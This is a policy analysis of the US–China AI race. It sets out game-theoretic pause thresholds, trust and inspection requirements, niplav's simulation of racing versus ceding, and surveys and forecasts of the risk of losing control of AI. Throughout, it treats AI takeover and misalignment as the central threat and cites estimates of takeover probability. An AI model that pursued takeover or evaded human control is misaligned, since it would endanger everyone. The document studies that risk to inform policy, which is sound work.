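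Under the formula for a joint pause, a state becomes more willing to pause as racing becomes more dangerous, as one would expect, but under the formula for a unilateral pause it becomes less willing. The table repeats the calculation for two equal states (W = 1, σ = 0.1) at other levels of risk.

| Risk when racing | Chance of beating a pausing rival | C at which a joint pause pays | C at which a unilateral pause pays |
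|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21 |
| 50% | 99% | 0 | 73 |

The unilateral threshold keeps rising until the risk reaches about 89 per cent. Taken at face value, this means a state facing a 50 per cent risk should be far more reluctant to pause alone than one facing a 5 per cent risk.

This is because Roussel and colleagues use the same quantity, 1 − s, for the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. A racer that accepts a 50 per cent risk becomes so fast that a pausing state almost never beats it. Pausing then gives up nearly all chance of winning and prevents almost no catastrophes. If the speed gain is held at its value for a 15 per cent risk and only the risk changes, the threshold falls as expected, from 8.9 at a risk of 15 per cent to 3.1 at 30 per cent and 0.7 at 50 per cent.

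The model's link between risk and speed has some merit, because developers would only cut corners that save time, and a rival willing to cut every corner is hard to beat. But part of the danger probably comes from the difficulty of the technology. That part makes nobody faster, and it would remain during a pause, although the model assumes that all risk would vanish. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys about AI in general, whose respondents were not asked how much of the danger is due to haste. The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 therefore hold only if haste causes all the danger. They are not estimates for a state whose engineers would face much the same risk at a slower pace.

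### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by someone who teaches philosophy, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while the risk of losing control of the AI is low. People who think a pause is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's model, the winner of a safe race gains W and the loser loses W. If control is lost, which happens with probability q whoever wins, both sides lose |D|. If nobody builds the AI, both get 0.

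A state that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − q)W − q|D|. If that is more than 0, each side is tempted to cheat on a pause and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than 0, a state that trusts its rival has nothing to gain by cheating, and the game is a stag hunt. The switch comes at

q* = W / (W + |D|).

When loss of control is as bad as winning is good, q* is 50 per cent. When it is 9 times as bad, q* is 10 per cent, and when it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1 per cent.

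The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that AI has nothing in common with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons but refrain from using them for fear of retaliation. With AI, according to Ash, building the weapon and firing it are the same act, so if a rival secretly builds a system and keeps control of it, there is no time left to retaliate. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

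According to the post, Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. For anyone who thinks doom is 9 times worse, a 10 per cent risk removes the motive to cheat even without retaliation, because the cheater's own system threatens it. A commenter on the post objected that the benefit of winning could exceed the harm of doom if the winner can use the whole universe's resources for its own ends. That would push q* above 50 per cent. The commenter also doubted that real decision-makers think this way, which seems right for governments, though perhaps less so for some founders of AI companies.

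Moving doom to 0 and a safe win to 1 turns the value of a world in which nobody builds into n = |D| / (W + |D|). Therefore

q* = 1 − n.

The break-even formula for a joint pause gives the same result, because racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 1 − p_o and the pause is worth n. With doom 9 times as bad as winning is good, n is 0.9. Without the cost of building, the upper limit of Tan's suicide region is the point at which 1 − π equals V / (V + D), which is q* in different notation. Tan's analysis and the post therefore give the same condition for when a state would prefer that nobody build the system, but they differ on whether that state can rely on its rival not to build it.

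If it can't, the post's model gives no reason to hold back. Against a rival that builds, building too is worth (1 − q)W more than standing aside, which is positive at any risk below 100 per cent, as in the earlier rule for equal risks. The post therefore does not imply that a 10 per cent risk is a reason to drop out alone.

Two states can both prefer a pause to a race and still each want to break the pause. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, two evenly matched states can each expect −q|D| if both race, which is worse than a pause at any risk above zero. They should therefore want an agreement even at a risk of 1 per cent. But each would also want to cheat on it at any risk up to q*, so below that level the agreement needs enforcement. Some governments might not want even an enforced agreement. According to the post, if a state gains more by winning than it loses by being beaten,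 both sides may prefer an open race when the risk is very low.

### How much trust a pause requires

Katzke and Futerman reach the same structure without any numbers and call it a trust dilemma. States prefer mutual restraint to a race, and they race only if they believe others will. Given their other assumptions, Katzke and Futerman hardly need a figure for the risk of losing control. A state that cares only about survival has an n of 1, so q* is 0 and any risk makes the game a stag hunt. If the state also wants to dominate, n is lower and the argument depends on an estimate of the risk.

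In a stag hunt everything depends on how confident each side is about the other, and the post's payoffs show how confident it has to be. If a state believes that its rival will keep to a pause with probability t, it should pause when

t ≥ (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a state facing an 11 per cent risk of doom must be 90 per cent sure that its rival will also pause before pausing makes sense. The required confidence falls to 63 per cent at a risk of 15 per cent, and to 44 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent. Just above q*, a pause is possible in theory but nearly useless in practice, because even slight suspicion would end it.

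Ash worries that a rival might build in secret. The post is right that q* does not depend on how bad losing is, but the amount of trust a state needs does. Suppose defeat is as bad as doom, and so 9 times as bad as winning is good. At a risk of 20 per cent, the state must then be 80 per cent sure that its rival will not build in secret, up from 44 per cent. Someone with a very low opinion of China can therefore accept everything in the post and still reject a treaty with weak inspections.

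Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, put the choice between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. The first country to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, whoever wins. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than a half. Mutual restraint is stable if

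(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Setting x at 18 per cent, as in the parity case of Roussel and colleagues, makes this gain about a third of the first mover's advantage. If the cost comes from a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe must then be about 2.1 times as large as that advantage. This is close to the 1.6 in Roussel and colleagues, even though the two models count the damage differently. The models differ on holding back alone. In the RAND model, the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country can't reduce the danger by holding back alone, and no catastrophe is bad enough to make doing so worthwhile.

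Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, any of which may produce the decisive system. Until one does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of ending the race, those returns weigh nine times as much as the temptation to grab the lead. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while the breakthrough is remote, provided the slower pace is also more profitable. If acceleration is more profitable from year to year, as AI companies' current spending suggests their investors believe, the interim returns make an agreement harder to keep.

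*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds sabotage to the list of options. In Root's first model, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each ends up sabotaging the other. Surprise weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike worsen the situation. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers to both countries, such as misalignment.

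All these analyses require some way for each side to check on the other. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chip is being used. They analyze when states would break an agreement based on these chips and conclude that it could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

The values defined earlier are enough to work out how much detection a pause needs. Let d be the chance that the other side catches a cheat in time, and let k be the value of the open race that follows. Breaking the agreement pays if

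(1 − d)(1 − p_o) + dk > n.

With an own risk of 5 per cent, an n of 0.9 and a v of 0.8, an undetected cheat can expect 0.95, so the agreement fails without inspections. If an open race between equals at the same risk is worth 0.855, cheating becomes worse than complying once the chance of being caught exceeds 53 per cent. Aarne and Petrie calculate that thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a batch of a thousand tampered ones. Training a leading model in secret would take a much larger batch, which inspectors would be more likely to catch. The tests would miss a stockpile of older chips that lack the processor, so the proposal also relies on registers of data centres and on intelligence agencies.

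### What the models can and cannot settle

The calculations above refute Ash's claim that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. They show that a pause can be in a state's interest at a much lower risk, if the state fears catastrophe enough and can watch its rival. They do not show that the United States or China is such a state, because the results depend on the cost C, the value n and the enmity parameter, which are preferences the modeller assumes.

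The models also assume more agreement between the players than exists. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same estimate of the risk. If Washington instead put it at 20 per cent and Beijing at 5 per cent, and both thought doom was 9 times as bad as winning is good, Washington would see a stag hunt and Beijing a prisoner's dilemma. Washington would keep to a pause if it trusted Beijing to do the same, but Beijing would break the pause if it could do so undetected. The easiest way to make the pause stable might be to convince the Chinese leadership that the danger is real, which no change to the American position would achieve.

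Neither country is a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president is also playing a game against the other party, on a four-year cycle, and may choose what wins that one. They leave out the option of continuing with more attention to safety, which is closer than a full stop to what most governments would consider. They illustrate their results with two values of σ but derive neither from data. The threshold for a unilateral pause is 8.9 with one value and 2.2 with the other, so a government could accept the rest of their analysis and still not know whether to stop.

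## Published numerical estimates for the United States and China

Very few people have estimated both countries' risks, put a value on each side's victory and worked out whether the United States should race. The fullest attempt is a blog post by the pseudonymous niplav (2024). *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* is a dialogue between a supporter of a pause and a sceptic, who settle their argument with a calculation. The result favoured racing, though niplav had expected it to favour restraint.

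### A simulated race

The post is about transformative AI, which would change the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. niplav uses a Monte Carlo simulation, giving each uncertain input a range of possible values. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates what racing and ceding would be worth, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results are the averages of these runs.

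In this model extinction is worth 0. A safe outcome is worth 1 on average if it comes from an international consortium with no competitors and no deadline. The average inputs are:

| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if safe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The US cedes and China wins | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
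| An international consortium builds it | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

"Catastrophe" here means any existential catastrophe that AI causes, which is slightly broader than loss of control.

niplav gives China the higher risk because the alignment problem gets less attention there. The difference is modest, partly because most of the difficulty may lie in the technology, and partly because a Chinese government that took the danger seriously could impose limits more consistently than an American one. If the United States drops out, China takes about four years longer and is more careful. The values are close together because niplav expects almost any government to do poorly with humanity's long-run future.

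Whichever country builds the system first wins the race. The median date for the United States to build it is about 2037, and China's is a year later. More recent forecasts tend to be earlier, but the dates affect the result only by determining who wins.

Racing is worth 0.754 and ceding 0.722. niplav then tests a third policy, in which the United States stays out of the race and tries to persuade China to join a consortium. If that fails, China builds the system alone. This policy is worth 0.748 if persuasion has a 10 per cent chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 if the chance is 20 per cent, slightly more. The sceptic in the dialogue finds 10 per cent believable and 20 per cent too high.

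The sceptic also objects to the bell curves used for the value of the future and would prefer curves with a long upper tail. Changing the curves would change how widely the results vary, but not which option is best, as long as the averages stayed the same. The simulation draws the risks and values independently, so anyone can reproduce its averages by multiplying the figures in the table.

### Where racing stops paying

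niplav doesn't calculate any break-even points. Those in the rest of this section are original to this report.

The value of racing, 0.754, lies between the value of an American victory, 0.855, and that of a Chinese victory, 0.64, which implies that the United States wins about 53 per cent of the simulated races. Chinese victories contribute 0.30 to the value of racing, so American victories have to contribute another 0.42 for racing to match ceding. They do so as long as the American misalignment risk is no higher than about 16 per cent. If the United States were certain to win, the limit would be 24 per cent.

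Other inputs can also reverse the result. With everything else unchanged, ceding becomes better if the American chance of winning falls below 38 per cent, or if China's risk if left alone falls below 11 per cent. Attempting a consortium becomes better than racing when its chance of success reaches about 13 per cent, which is between the sceptic's estimate and the one he rejects.

These inputs also contain the assumption that racing adds no danger overall. The risk averages 14.7 per cent in a race, based on 10 per cent if the United States wins and 20 per cent if China wins, compared with 15 per cent if the United States cedes. Racing comes out ahead because a safe outcome is worth slightly more on average after a race (0.88) than after ceding (0.85). People who oppose the race mostly do so because they think it makes a catastrophe more likely, so they would reject that assumption.

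niplav rejects it as well. The post uses a 10 per cent risk to represent a typical reader, but a footnote gives the author's own estimate as about 55 per cent. In a later reply, niplav put the risk at about 60 per cent, mostly from races, and at 45 per cent if there is no race. The reasoning was that time would allow the known safety methods to work where they can, but would not help if the problem is too hard for them.

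In the same model, if the risk is 60 per cent whichever side wins a race, racing is worth 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.35. If the risk is 45 per cent when the United States cedes, ceding is worth 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47. Ceding is now better, by more than three times racing's earlier margin. The 15-point gap between the two risks reverses the result. If the risk without a race is 45 per cent, racing is better only if the risk in a race is below 47 per cent.

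The 45 per cent figure is the risk in a world without a race, and the risk might be higher if China builds the system alone. But the result reverses if ceding to China carries a risk below 59 per cent, which is almost as high as the risk in a race.

### Slowing down without dropping out

Michael Dickens, who replied to the post, had built a similar model a few weeks earlier. In his rough draft, racing came out as bad, and he said he had to contort the inputs to get the opposite answer. He did not list those inputs in his reply, so there is no threshold to compare with niplav's, but he did explain where he thought niplav's model went wrong.

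His main objection is that niplav assumes China is certain to win if the United States does not race. Each country speeds up when the other does, so China might slow down if the United States did. He proposed using separate probabilities for an American win with a race and without one. niplav called this a good point and agreed that the United States could slow down and still have a better than even chance of finishing first.

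Slowing down can be better than racing even if it leaves the United States with much less than an even chance of winning. Suppose a slower American project is no safer than a hurried one, so its victory is still worth 0.855, and a Chinese victory is worth 0.72. Slowing down then matches racing if the United States keeps a 24 per cent chance of winning. If the slower pace halves the American risk to 5 per cent, an 18 per cent chance is enough.

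Dickens also thought that China would be safer with no competitor than the United States would be in a race, though he called this debatable. If so, China's risk would be below 10 per cent, which is under the 11 per cent limit, and ceding would be better even if China were certain to win. Either objection alone would reverse the result.

There is some support for the idea that China would slow down too. *America First*, a newsletter essay, describes a simplified view in which American laboratories advance the frontier and Chinese ones train their models on the output of American models. Chinese laboratories can stay close behind this way, but they may not be able to overtake if American laboratories slow down or stop releasing their best work. This argument fails if Chinese laboratories can make the next advances themselves.

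Most proposed safety measures would slow a country far too little to change its place in the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing and estimates that safety legislation would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, which would shrink the advantage from 10 to about 9.8. In niplav's model, cutting the American misalignment risk from 10 to 9 per cent is worth giving up about two percentage points of the chance of winning, and cutting it to 5 per cent is worth letting that chance fall from 53 to 44 per cent. Reducing the computing advantage by 2 per cent seems unlikely to lower the chance of winning by even two percentage points, although a long pause could lower it by far more.

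*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a more demanding version called Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months and is willing to spend several of those months on safety. The plan would also suit an American government that wants to reduce the risk as much as possible without losing to China. One of niplav's readers likewise wanted a country well ahead to spend its lead on safety. niplav replied that a wider gap and an earlier arrival date might reverse the model's answer. In the current model, though, a wider gap makes racing more attractive, because the American risk stays at 10 per cent however large the lead is. The answer changes only if the model allows the United States to trade some of its lead for safety.

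### If the attempt at cooperation fails

Several readers objected that hardly anyone proposes ceding the race unconditionally. One expected most supporters of a pause to say that the United States should lift it if China refused to cooperate. The campaign group Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten treats as the extreme end of the movement, asks for a treaty that China would also sign. Another reader, who supports an international project, said that a promise never to compete would remove China's reason to join such a project. niplav replied that the analysis was then not aimed at those readers, but that some people do favour stopping alone and might be right if the numbers were slightly different.

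This objection undermines the 13 per cent threshold, which exists only because the model makes the United States stay out of the race while it negotiates. The chance of success an attempt needs depends on what happens if it fails:

| If the attempt fails | Value | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| The US races as well as before | 0.754 | Any |
| China builds alone and takes its time | 0.72 | 13% |
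| China wins a race | 0.64 | 34% |

If failed talks would not harm the United States, any chance of success makes talks worthwhile. Failed talks would probably cause some delay, however. With a 5 per cent chance of success, talks are still worth trying if failure would lower the American chance of winning by less than 5.5 percentage points.

The last row represents a fear that Sammy Martin expressed when discussing *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which he published with Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke in December 2024. The analysis compares three strategies: racing for a strategic advantage, developing AI in cooperation with partners, and a global moratorium. Martin called a half-successful moratorium the worst of all worlds if alignment is feasible, because the countries that obeyed it would lose the chance to build defences and the lead could pass to the most reckless developer.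 In niplav's terms, such a failure is worth 0.64 or less, and the moratorium needs at least a one-in-three chance of success.

The analysis contains no numerical threshold. It supports racing only if alignment is very probably easy or moderately difficult, the racing country expects to win, and there is good evidence that a race is unavoidable. Its recommendations are for someone who already knows how hard alignment is. Martin accepted that a model with probabilities for each level of difficulty would strengthen the case for a moratorium, especially if short timelines or hard alignment were reasonably likely. He also wrote that he did not support racing on current evidence, although he thought Western control of AI would be much better than Chinese control.

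The nearest current equivalent of the consortium is the agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. They report that about 99 per cent of the computing capacity relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. If this is right, a country would notice that the agreement had failed before it had lost the race, so the plan would be closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

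The consortium's 2 per cent risk may be too low. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7 per cent risk of an AI takeover even with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. At that risk, with everything else unchanged, the consortium's break-even chance would rise from 13 to 16 per cent. But Greenblatt put the risk at 75 per cent if developers make almost no effort on safety. A race that dangerous would be worth 0.22. An attempt at cooperation with a 24 per cent chance of success would then be better than racing, even if failure meant certain extinction.

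### Whether one country's choice is evidence about the other's

One reader thought the model's biggest omission was the possibility that the two governments reason alike. If both believe that a slower pace would be better for the world, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The reader argued that a simple expected-value calculation gives the wrong answer when both sides of the dilemma reason alike.

This is a dispute about decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the right action depends only on the effects of each option. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who cannot influence the other's choice should therefore betray the other, because betrayal leaves him better off in either case. Under some rival theories, a prisoner who faces an exact copy of himself should stay silent, because the copy will make the same choice. On that view, an American decision to race could be bad partly because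 it is correlated with a Chinese decision to race, even if it does not cause it.

Another reader replied that the United States and China are far from being copies of each other. He added that causal decision theory does not always recommend racing, because governments respond to each other over time and can make their restraint conditional. The first reader answered that if both sides know how many rounds there will be, they will certainly betray each other in the last one, which makes it rational to betray in the round before, and so on back to the first. Other participants pointed out that real opponents often reciprocate good behaviour, and that nobody knows which round will be the last. niplav regretted not knowing how to include any of this in the model.

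Suppose that, in the model, American restraint comes with some probability of Chinese restraint, and that mutual restraint is as good as the consortium. Restraint is then better than racing if that probability is above 13 per cent. A causal decision theorist would count only the Chinese restraint that the American decision causes. Someone who holds a rival theory might also count restraint that comes from similar reasoning, and would reach 13 per cent more easily. But if an American pause can influence Beijing by making a treaty more credible, the pause could be justified under both theories.

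### Guessed numbers and false precision

One reader raised the more basic complaint that niplav had made up so many numbers that the calculation was pointless, and suggested simply ranking the outcomes from best to worst. niplav replied that calculating an expected value requires probabilities as well as values, and that one should not expect trying harder to estimate something to make the estimate worse.

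The reply is right about rankings. niplav and niplav's typical reader rank the outcomes in the same order, but the United States should race under one set of risks and cede under the other. But the complaint is fair about the precision of the result. Racing leads by only 0.03, and an American risk of 17 per cent instead of 10 would put ceding ahead. Few people could say with any confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

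The same reader suggested that a committed pessimist would score every race and every Chinese or American victory at 0, the same as extinction, and would assign much value only to shutting down all development. Another participant confirmed that this was essentially his own view. With those scores, the decision depends only on which policy is more likely to lead to a shutdown.

Another criticism was that the simulation draws the American and Chinese dates independently, as if the two countries were working on different technologies. It might have the United States succeed in 2031 and China in 2058. A one-year lead therefore hardly matters, and the United States wins only 53 per cent of the time. One reader proposed setting the Chinese date a year after the American one, give or take about a year. The United States would then win 84 per cent of the races, racing would be worth 0.82, and the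 break-even American risk would rise from 16 to 22 per cent.

niplav agreed that this was a better method and later reported that linking the dates made no perceptible difference. That is hard to reconcile with the reader's figures, which would triple the advantage of racing. The size of the lead matters a great deal once the dates are linked. With a lead of three months, close to the recent measurement of 93 days for downloadable models, and the same year of uncertainty, the United States would win 60 per cent of the time and the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

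### Other calculations

No other published work gives a comparable set of estimates for both countries. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds apply to any two rival states, and Rendall and colleagues' October 2026 case against an American race does not include an expected-value calculation. A few other works give some of the estimates.

Currie's draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), models a race between two teams, which could be countries or companies. The loser receives 20 to 30 per cent less income than the winner. This range is based partly on Japan after the Second World War, where income per head had reached about 77 per cent of America's by 1980. Currie also assumes that people value a year of life at about six years of consumption, roughly the current American figure.

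On the common scale, these assumptions give a v between 0.94 and 0.96. If the rival's risk is 15 per cent, a state should stop racing when its own risk reaches 18 to 20 per cent, which is close to niplav's limit. But the inputs are very favourable to the loser. Japan surrendered to a country that then chose to help rebuild it, and the thesis counts only lost income. A government that fears losing its independence would therefore accept a higher risk.

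The thesis also gives an example in which the leader has half the head start it would need to develop AI at the best pace without being overtaken. It speeds up so much that the chance of survival falls from 67 to 25 per cent. The leader still prefers this to losing the race, even though people's expected welfare is lower than if nobody had developed AI. Survivors consume about a million times as much as before, but this doesn't make up for the lower chance of survival.

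A decision-maker with no rival accepts far less risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who wants the best for everyone and can refuse transformative AI. The planner accepts it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If nearly all the danger comes fifty years later, the limit is 1.2 per cent. In the formula for a joint pause, a limit of 0.28 per cent corresponds to an n of 0.997. These limits are far below niplav's 16 per cent largely because the planner can avoid the danger by refusing the technology, while a United States that cedes the race still faces a 15 per cent risk from China.

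Some studies assume one of the inputs instead of estimating it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) assumes that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as an American one, because either country's superintelligence would probably be misaligned. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to race, but that conclusion depends on the assumption rather than on estimates of each country's misalignment risk.

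*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), in which Aarne and Petrie analyse their proposal for verifiable AI chips, goes to the other extreme and sets v to 0. This treats being overpowered by a rival state as no better than a nuclear war or an AI takeover. They call this unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines, and warn that a more realistic value could make breaking an agreement more tempting when the risk of doom is low. In the earlier example of inspections, with an own risk of 5 per cent and an n of 0.9, cheating stops being worthwhile at an 11 per cent chance of detection if v is 0, but only at 53 per cent if v is 0.8, because a higher v gives a cheat who is caught less to fear from the race that follows.

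## Surveys, forecasts and tests of the risk of losing control

niplav's result depends on whether the American risk is closer to 10 or to 17 per cent. A government looking for an answer would find plenty of published estimates of the danger from AI, but almost none of the two probabilities it needs.

The conditional probability p_o assumes that the United States races and reaches superintelligence first, while p_r assumes that it cedes and China gets there first. Surveys usually ask for one overall probability that AI causes a disaster, which averages over all possible futures, including those without superintelligence. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10 per cent, thinks all of it comes from superintelligence, and sees a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence is ever built. That person must put the risk at 20 per cent if it is built.

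An estimate of the overall risk reveals very little about p_r, because few people expect the United States to cede. A researcher might put the overall risk at 15 per cent and the chance of ceding at 5 per cent. If she thinks China would run a 5 per cent risk after an American withdrawal, her estimate implies a risk of 15.5 per cent in all other futures. If she thinks China would run a 50 per cent risk, the implied figure is 13.2 per cent. Her survey answer is 15 per cent either way, but at a v of 0.8 the break-even p_o is 24 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. Her answer is a better guide to p_o, provided she expects the race to continue and the United States to win it.

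### Surveys of AI researchers

Most writers on the subject cite one survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues released as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and later published in a journal (2025). In 2023 they contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. Participants estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at every task, and answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

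| Event | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

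The question about inability to control AI is the closest to loss of control. Its median estimate was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mention of losing control may have raised the estimates.

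Only the question about long-run effects is conditional on the AI existing, which makes it more like p_o. Excluding futures without such AI should raise the estimate, but the mean was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the general question about extinction. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and seeing the good outcomes on the same page may have made the extremely bad one seem less likely.

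Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the answers. They cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million. The lower estimates came from people who had seen examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

A government also has to choose between the median and the mean. If it considers each respondent equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because the median understates how much the few respondents who expect disaster add to the expected loss. A state with a v of 0.9 and a perfectly safe rival has a break-even own risk of 10 per cent, so it should race if it uses the median of 5 per cent as its own risk and cede if it uses the mean of 16.2 per cent. The 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues assume is close to the mean.

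It is unclear how much the respondents know about the problem. Only 10.3 per cent said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. This may be because learning about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people are more inclined to learn about it.

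More recent surveys don't settle the matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the general extinction question and found a mean of 50.5 per cent, but these people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023 only 35 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a preference for slowing down doesn't show how high a respondent thinks the risk is.

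*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models, instead of human experts, to estimate the existential risk from AI. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. The researchers think the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes the surveys of human experts, so their answers add no independent evidence.

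### Forecasting panels

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or two. AI researchers know the technology but have no special record of forecasting. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent.

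The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagree so much. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI discussed the question at length in 2023. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, so an average of the two would not represent either group's view.

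The same institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The forecasts were conditional on the pace of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

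| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This survey comes closest to what the comparison needs, because its rapid scenario assumes that somebody builds very powerful AI. But the scenario does not specify which country builds it or how hard that country had to race. The survey also measures expectations of mass death rather than loss of control, so it could count a war fought by obedient AI weapons but would leave out an AI takeover that did not kill many people.

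The panel disagreed about whether smaller accidents would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, most often through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Someone who expects such a warning and expects governments to respond has reason to give a lower p_o than someone who thinks the first serious failure will be impossible to recover from.

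The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can outperform skilled professionals at nearly all desk work, in 2050. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Underestimating progress should not much affect the estimates for the rapid scenario, because the institute told everyone to assume rapid progress, but it does make the slow scenario less relevant.

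### Estimates by individuals

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Smith (2026) quotes his estimate in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records higher figures from two other researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. Chivers (2026) reports the reaction of Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

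| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
| Paul Christiano | "meaningful risk" | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "the very near term" |
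| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | "Doom", variously defined | None given |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", variously defined | None given |

The estimates in lists of this kind often refer to very different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's estimate as 46 per cent. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, that was the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent in the same post. Amodei's range, from an interview that year, covered people misusing AI and states fighting over it as well as failures of the systems themselves. Both men's estimates of loss of control were therefore lower than the figures usually quoted for them.

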